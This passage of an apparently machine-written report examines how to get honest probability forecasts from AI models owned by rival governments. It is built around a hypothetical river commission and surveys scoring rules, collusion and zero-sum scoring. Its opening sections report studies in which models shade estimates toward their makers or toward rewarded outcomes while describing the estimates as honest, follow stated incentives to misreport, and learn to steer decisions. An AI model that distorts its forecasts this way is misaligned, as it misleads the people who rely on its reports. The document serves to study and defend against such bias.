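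*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. It gave models pairs of prompts that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks for the probability that the AI bubble will burst. Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias against Google. Claude's summarised reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely described the estimate as biased.

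In another test, the user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total and added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates drifted towards the side that triggered the donation. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure in steps to 36 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest in its reasoning. Qwen models, made by Alibaba, more often said openly that they were aiming to help the good cause.

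Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases were small, that the tests weren't high-stakes, and that they developed most of the tests on Claude models first, which probably makes Claude look worse than the others. A model without a measured bias might also have no preference between the outcomes. Still, the models showed these biases without being asked to. If models favour their own makers, averaging the river models would cancel part of the bias, since the three owners want different things. A preference that all the models share, such as one for outcomes that seem morally good, would remain after averaging.

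An owner can also steer a model by choosing the context in its prompt. In *OptimismBench*, adding one favourable sentence, such as one saying that a startup's founder had experience, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Part of this shift is reasonable, because experience is evidence, but a ministry could shift a flood forecast in the same way by choosing which true facts to include. When the question stated the base rate, all the models repeated it, which suggests that an agreed base rate leaves less room for steering.

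The same paper's main result, that 14 of 16 models are optimistic, is weaker than it sounds, because the score behind it measures incoherence and can't show a lean towards good outcomes. The researchers asked each model separately for the probabilities of success and failure, and scored it by how far their sum exceeded 100%. A model that gives 60% to success and 50% to failure scores +10, although it has overstated both. A model that gives 90% to success and 10% to failure scores zero, however unjustified the 90% is.

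Other experiments gave the models an explicit reason to mislead. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, showed eight models a number between 0 and 1 and told them that their payoff would be highest if the person they advised acted on a slightly larger number. Game theory predicts that an adviser with a known bias will give only vague answers, because the listener would discount a precise one. The models instead reported almost exactly the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to be honest, or to maximise their payoff, made hardly any difference.

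A listener who knows the bias can easily undo this kind of exaggeration, and it didn't benefit the models. But the river commission wouldn't know how large each government's bias was. Some models can also be subtler. After a hint about how many intervals the best vague answer should have, the newer reasoning models gave a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the older models almost never did.

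Two further papers suggest that models follow an incentive more readily when it is spelled out than when they must work it out themselves. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose how to report the factors behind an answer. When they were given the expected payoff of each report, they almost always chose the one with the highest payoff, honest or not. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit, they followed the incentive much less closely. In *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026), language-model traders whose reports could influence how much capital they received misreported in only 4 of 1,200 decisions. Four cases are too few to show whether misreporting would have benefited them, so the traders may have been honest only because they saw nothing to gain. An owner that wants its model to shade a forecast can therefore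 state the incentive in the prompt.

None of these experiments pooled forecasts from models with separate owners to decide something the owners or the models cared about, so there is no direct evidence of how often, or by how much, AI forecasts would be shaded in that setting. The river governments could collect some by adapting the method of Betley and colleagues. They would ask each model about the same dam twice, with the upstream and downstream countries' names swapped, and compare the answers. A gap would reveal a model that favours its owner. The test requires each owner to let its neighbours query its model directly, and it can't detect a ministry that changes the model's forecast afterwards.

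## Rewarding honest forecasts

Unlike a test of the models, a payment for accuracy can also influence the ministries that report the forecasts. The payment depends only on the forecast the commission receives and what then happens on the river, so nobody has to inspect a model. The aim is for a ministry to lose more than it gains by reporting a false forecast.

### Why a proper score makes honesty pay

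Suppose a government believes that the chance of a wet spring is q, and reports p. The Brier score it expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term measures how unpredictable the spring is, given what the government knows, and no report can change it. The first term is zero for an honest report and positive for any other. A government that believes the probability is 5% but reports 2% expects its score to be worse by 0.03², or 0.0009. If the commission paid a fixed sum minus 1 million euros per unit of Brier score, misreporting would cost the government 900 euros on average.

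This calculation relies on three assumptions that aren't safe on the river: that the commission will eventually see whether the event happened, that the government doesn't care what the commission does with the forecast, and that the government isn't cooperating with other forecasters.

### When only one option's outcome is seen

The commission can score only the forecasts for the schedule it chooses, so an upstream government that cares only about its score can gain by lying. If it reports its honest flood risks of 5% under "adopt" and 10% under "keep", the pooled risk rises by 2.7 points and the old schedule stays. The commission then scores the 10%, and the government expects a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If it instead reports 2% under "adopt", the new schedule goes ahead and it expects 0.0475 + 0.0009 = 0.0484. The lie nearly halves its expected loss because, by its own estimates,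 floods are rarer under the new schedule and so easier to forecast. Larger payments would increase the incentive to lie.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that when a decision-maker consults one forecaster and always takes the option that looks best, no score that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both the best option and an honest forecast for it. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) repeats their example, in which one option has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69, since the decision-maker takes the first option. If the forecaster instead claims that the first option has only a 20% chance and forecasts the second accurately, the decision-maker takes the second, and the forecaster expects a better score of −0.56.

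One way out is to let chance make some of the decisions. Yiling Chen and Ian Kash worked out which scores make honesty optimal for a given decision rule, including rules that are partly random, and Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, derive the same result from a broader theorem. The simplest version divides the score by the probability of the option that was taken. Suppose the commission takes the schedule with the better pooled forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The expected payment is

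0.95 × (score for the favourite ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (score for the other ÷ 0.05),

which is just the sum of the two scores. The probabilities cancel, so a government can't improve its payment by influencing them. The upstream government would expect a total Brier score of 0.1375 if it reported honestly and 0.1384 if it reported 2%. The same cancellation works for each of the three governments, whatever the others report.

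The drawback is that the commission must run the worse schedule one time in twenty and multiply every payment by 20 when it does. Frongillo and Kash's formula gives no incentive for honesty about an option that has no chance of being chosen, so the commission can't rule out dangerous options in advance and still reward honest forecasts about them. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities that the formula needs.

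The other solution is to pay for good results. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) shows that any payment that leads an expert to recommend the best option and forecast its outcome honestly amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. For example, a consultant who owns part of a firm wants the firm to choose well. If the firm offers more shares at rising prices, the consultant will buy until the price exceeds what they expect a share to be worth, which reveals their forecast.

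This kind of payment cannot elicit any other information without distorting the expert's recommendation. A 1% risk of a 500-million-euro dam collapse and a 5% risk of a 100-million-euro flood both cost 5 million euros on average, so the payment gives the expert no reason to tell the commission which risk it faces. With several experts, the client must also prevent short selling of shares, because a short-seller profits when the project fails.

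Shares require the commission to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers hard in general. They also give the three governments a common goal but not common beliefs, so each government still gains by exaggerating if the commission averages their reports.

Boeken and colleagues propose two repairs. One adds a suitably scaled accuracy score to a payment based on results. If the accuracy score can never be worth more than 10,000 euros, an expert won't recommend a plan that lowers the value of its own shares by more than that, although it may still be tempted when two plans are nearly equal. The other bases the payment on an estimate of the distance between the forecast and the true probability. In the Brier formula above, this keeps (p − q)² and drops q(1 − q), the term that made the upstream government prefer the more predictable schedule. If the commission could observe two independent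 outcomes under the same schedule, y₁ and y₂, each coded 0 or 1, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) would average exactly (p − q)². That might be feasible for daily water releases, but a five-year flood forecast has only one outcome.

### When the owner cares about the decision

Suppose the new schedule is worth 2 million euros to the upstream government, and that misreporting by three percentage points secures it. Even if the commission could observe the outcome under both schedules, the lie would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0009. To outweigh the 2 million euros, the commission would have to pay more than 2.2 billion euros per unit of Brier score.

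Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes paying forecasters to offset their stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park or in a private banquet hall, depending on the chance of rain, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If she gains 500 euros when the mayor rents the hall, the mayor could pay her 500 euros when the ceremony is in the park. She then gets the same amount either way and has no reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. She also has no reason to be accurate, so the mayor adds a proper score.

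A cheaper version charges her 500 euros whenever the mayor chooses the hall. This works equally well if she has to give a forecast, but if forecasting is optional and she expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway, she would do better to stay silent and keep the 500. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal equals a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision that the forecast produced. The expert doesn't need to know the decision rule in advance, as long as the client promises to subtract her gain whichever decision it takes. Without such a payment, keeping the rule secret would weaken the temptation to lie but not remove it.

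To use this on the river, the commission would have to know what each government gains or loses under each schedule, with and without a flood. It would charge the upstream government 2 million euros when the new schedule goes ahead and reimburse the downstream government for flood damage. This would in effect insure the capital, giving it less reason to raise its levees. Each government would also have a reason to misstate its stake. For example, the upstream government could keep 1 million euros by reporting a gain of only 1 million.

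Boutilier calculates that if the client knows each of the expert's possible gains to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or at most δ if the client consistently uses one end of each range, such as the lower. Suppose the commission knows the stakes to within 100,000 euros. With payments based on the Brier score, it could keep any misreport below three percentage points by paying about 111 million euros per unit of score. This is a twentieth of what it would need without compensation, but still a lot of money for one forecast. Boutilier advises consulting experts whose interests are small or match the client's, or who can be made to take part at a loss.

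His model also assumes that the client sees the outcome whatever it decides, as with rain. Flood risk depends on the schedule, so the commission would need to combine compensation with one of the remedies for unseen outcomes.

### Collusion

Suppose three forecasters believe that an event has a 40%, 50% and 90% chance, and a client scores each of them separately. If they all agree to report 60% instead, their total Brier score improves by 0.14 whatever happens:

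| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| All report 60% | 0.48 | 1.08 |

Forecasters who are each paid by the same quadratic scoring rule can collude by all reporting the average of their forecasts. If their forecasts differ, this raises their total payment whatever the outcome, by an amount proportional to the sum of the squared differences between each forecast and the average. They can agree beforehand how to share the extra money so that each of them is certain to gain.

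Chun and Shachter (2011) show in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* that whenever the members of a group disagree, every strictly proper score lets them collude to raise their total score whatever the outcome, which the paper calls arbitrage. They do this by all reporting the pooled forecast that matches the score, which for the Brier score is the average of their forecasts. Paying forecasters by their score relative to the group average doesn't solve the problem, because in a group of three, two can still gain at the expense of the third.

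With equal weights, the linear pool is 60% whether the forecasters report honestly or all submit the same forecast. But if the commission gave the first forecaster a weight of 0.6 because of a better record, the honest pool would have been 52%. The commission also couldn't update that record, because three identical reports don't show who was more accurate. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, add that the client can't tell whether the forecasters really agreed, which it may need to know before deciding whether to ask for more opinions. It also can't work back to the honest reports. In this example, any shared report from 54.6% to 63.7% guarantees a profit.

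Neyman and Roughgarden found the first payments that make every forecaster's honest report strictly best and rule out arbitrage by a group of any size. For three forecasters and a yes/no event, their formula is equivalent to paying each one

4 × (Brier score of the other two's average) − (own Brier score) + b × (the other two's average probability for what happened),

where b is negative or at least 8. A forecaster can affect only the middle term, so honesty remains best for anyone acting alone. The first two terms make a group's total depend only on the average of its reports. In the example, they add up to 1.44 if the event happens and 3.24 if it doesn't, whether the three report honestly or all say 60%. The last term ensures that if a group shifts its average, it loses money under at least one outcome.

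The group may still gain on average by colluding. Suppose b is 8 and all three forecasters believe 60%. If they report honestly, their expected total payment is 14.64. If they all report 100%, they receive a total of 24 when the event happens and 9 when it doesn't, for an average of 18. Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any strictly proper payment could prevent this kind of collusion, which they call expected arbitrage.

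*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) proposes using chance to prevent gains from collusion. After the forecasters report, the client pairs them at random, and each receives the difference between their own score and their partner's. Alternatively, the client arranges them in a random ring and compares each with the one before. Edwards argues that colluders can't gain because one's gain is another's loss, but for pairs this holds only when the colluders are paired with each other. Suppose two of four forecasters believe 40% and 80%, but both report 60%. If they are paired with each other, they neither gain nor lose overall compared with reporting honestly. If they are paired with the two outsiders, they gain a combined 0.08 whatever the outcome. A ring of three has the same weakness, as two colluders with these beliefs gain a combined 0.04 on average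 over the possible orders. The question that Neyman and Roughgarden raised therefore still seems open, and the river governments shouldn't rely on random pairing.

### Scoring models against each other

With two forecasters, paying each the difference between their scores rules out arbitrage immediately, because the total is always zero. Hudson shows that the same payment solves the problem of unseen outcomes, under a strong assumption. Subtracting one expected Brier score from another gives

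(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

for the first forecaster. The unpredictability term q(1 − q) has cancelled, so neither forecaster gains by steering the client towards an option that is easy to predict. With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others'.

Hudson pairs this payment with an optimistic decision rule. For each option, the client takes the most favourable forecast that anyone has given, and then chooses the option that looks best. Hudson's proof that this leads to the best choice in equilibrium assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and has three steps:

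- In any equilibrium, every forecaster expects a payment of zero.
- If somebody makes a bad option look better than the best one, a rival can report the truth about the bad option without changing the choice, because the client still acts on the favourable forecast. The rival then expects a profit, so this wasn't an equilibrium.
- If somebody makes the best option look worse than it is, a rival can report the truth about it, have it chosen and expect a profit.

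The client therefore always takes the best option and receives honest forecasts for it. Hudson also proves that, among payments that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Forecasters have no reason to lie about the rejected options, but they have only a weak reason to be accurate about them. Their forecasts can't be wildly wrong, because a rival could then profit by getting the client to take the misjudged option.

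Suppose the true flood risks are 12% under "adopt" and 10% under "keep", and both the upstream and downstream models predict these risks correctly. If the upstream government reports 5% under "adopt", the optimistic rule picks the new schedule. The downstream government reports 12% and expects to win 0.07² = 0.0049 from the upstream government. This penalizes the lie, but the payment would have to be very large to outweigh a stake of 2 million euros.

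A commission that does not want to discard unfavourable forecasts can average all the forecasts instead. Hudson shows that averaging elicits honest forecasts when there are two forecasters. With three or more, it does so if groups of forecasters can coordinate their replies to a lie, or if the commission occasionally leaves a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average. The commission can also randomise among the options it finds acceptable, which elicits honest forecasts for all of those options without risking a catastrophic option.

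The main obstacle on the river is the assumption of shared beliefs, since each government has secret data. Under "adopt", the two reports are 5% and 30%, so if each government trusts its own model, each expects to win 0.25² = 0.0625 from the other. Under "keep", where they report 10% and 15%, each expects to win only 0.0025. Both would therefore rather have the commission choose the new schedule because they disagree more about it, even though the payment was supposed to make them indifferent. Hudson leaves open the case where the parties have different information.

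Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. In training, each network could learn how its forecasts affected the client's choice. Networks trained on an ordinary score became the most accurate about whichever action the client took. However, their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the client's results stopped improving. Zero-sum training avoided both problems and corrected networks that had already learned to forecast this way. In one version, the rival forecasts came from the same network with different parts switched off at random, which made them disagree slightly. This is the closest the experiments came to testing forecasters with different information.

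### Paying for outcomes that a forecast leaves out

Honest probabilities for an incomplete list of harms can still mislead, as when one model forecasts algae blooms and the others never mention them. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, extend joint scoring to the list itself. In their example, a company can keep its old software or switch to a new version:

| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure |
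|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the company | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% |
| New version | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% |

The old software has an expected value of 7.6, against 7.45 for the new version. If the forecast merges the two successes and the company treats them as equally likely, the old software still wins, by 7.9 to 7.375. If it also merges the two failures, the new version wins by 7.75 to 7.4, and the company makes the wrong choice even though all the probabilities were honest.

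Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment can reliably make a single forecaster supply the right list. Sometimes the shortest list is enough, so the payment must favour it in those cases. The forecaster can then give the shortest list every time, and the client can't tell when something is missing.

Two forecasters can do better. The first proposes a list, and the second may split any item on it into finer ones. Each earns more for a simpler list, but the second also collects a transfer from the first if the finer list changes the client's decision. The transfer is 4 units, while the first forecaster can earn at most 2 from simplicity, so it never gains by hiding a distinction that matters. In equilibrium, the first gives the simplest list for which no further detail would change the decision, and the second repeats it. In a variant, the first forecaster may reply with still more detail.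 If that changes the decision back, the second loses its reward, which discourages half-truths. When the forecasters must also supply the probabilities, the mechanism adds Hudson's zero-sum score.

If the upstream government forecast only river floods, the downstream government would earn the transfer by listing algae blooms separately, provided that doing so changed which schedule was chosen. But the upstream model must have enough information about algae to detect an exaggerated figure, because if the 12% forecast keeps the old schedule in place, no later observation will show that the forecast was too high.

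In the first experiment, a model saw an image of a handwritten digit and chose which pixels to reveal to a second model, the judge. After training on these rewards, the first model revealed about 35 pixels for one digit and 54 for two, and the judge was right more than 98.5% of the time. In the second experiment, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, choose between two pieces of code that Sonnet couldn't see. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests. Insisting on brevity cut this to just under two, but the judge then made worse choices. Prompts that described the reward rules led to fewer tests and better choices than prompts in ordinary language.

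Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open models on the rewards. After training, six proposed fewer tests, and accuracy barely changed for seven. The smallest model failed to learn the task and proposed many more tests. In every experiment, the same model played both roles, and no model had a stake in the result. The experiments therefore show that models can follow these incentives, but not that rival owners would follow them.

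### Training a model without rewards for consequences

All these payments are meant to offset a forecaster's interest in the decision. The consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose for the Scientist AI Predictor is meant to keep the model from having such an interest at all. If this works, nobody needs to know the model's preferences or find it a well-informed rival, and the model has no incentive to distort its forecasts for rejected options.

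Hudson's experiments offer a little support. Blocking the training signal that ran through the client's decision reduced steering about as much as scoring a network against an exact copy of itself. Scoring the network against a slightly different version of itself worked faster and better. Hudson also warns that a model trained only on past data might still learn to steer, for instance if it searches for the answer with the best expected score, or if competition favours models that steer.

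The two approaches can conflict. Suppose the commission pays the upstream ministry for its forecasts, and the ministry keeps whichever version of its model earned the most. The effects of the forecasts then influence which version is kept, which consequence-invariance forbids, and a version that nudged the commission towards predictable schedules would have an advantage. Giving more weight to the models with the best scores creates a similar pressure. An owner who wants to use both approaches would have to reward the staff who pass on the forecasts, without letting the payments influence training or model selection.

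### Who could run the payments

Zero-sum scores need no outside money, since the governments pay one another. The payments that prevent arbitrage don't balance, but a fixed entry fee could cover them without changing anyone's incentives. Randomised decisions are harder to fund because they sometimes multiply a payment by 20 or more. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance arrangement that passes this risk from the organiser to a third party. A five-year forecast pays out five years later, so the governments would probably have to put the money in a joint account at the start. Otherwise, the loser could leave the treaty without paying.

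Somebody must also decide whether the flood happened. If the downstream government reads the gauge at its own capital, it can influence the result on which its payment depends. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives a condition under which honesty survives this:

honesty's advantage > stake in the decision + 2 × L × ε.

The advantage of honesty is the expected reward a forecaster would lose by lying. L is the most that the reward can vary with the recorded outcome, and ε is the most that the forecaster can shift that outcome's probability. The factor of two arises because a forecaster can both influence which outcome is recorded and tailor its report to a biased judge.

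Larger payments raise the advantage of honesty and L in the same proportion. They can therefore outweigh a forecaster's stake in the decision, but they can't make up for its influence over the judge. For a government that believes 5% and is tempted to report 2%, the advantage is only 0.0009 per unit of payment, while L is about 0.9. Honesty then requires ε to be below about 0.05 percentage points, even if the government has no stake in the decision. For water levels, automatic gauges run by an outside body might come close to meeting this limit. The limit would be much harder to meet for a harm that takes judgement to identify, such as "serious ecological damage", and it would be unwise to let one of the governments' language models decide whether such a harm had occurred.

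Even a perfect payment goes to a ministry and not to its model. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated agents that each held private information and learned directly from scores designed for decisions. A ministry can choose whether to train its model on the score, and paying the ministry does not in itself change a model that favours one schedule for reasons of its own. The payment gives the ministry a reason to look for such a bias and correct it, but five-year forecasts provide little to learn from, and the ministry will probably have replaced the model several times before the first payment arrives.
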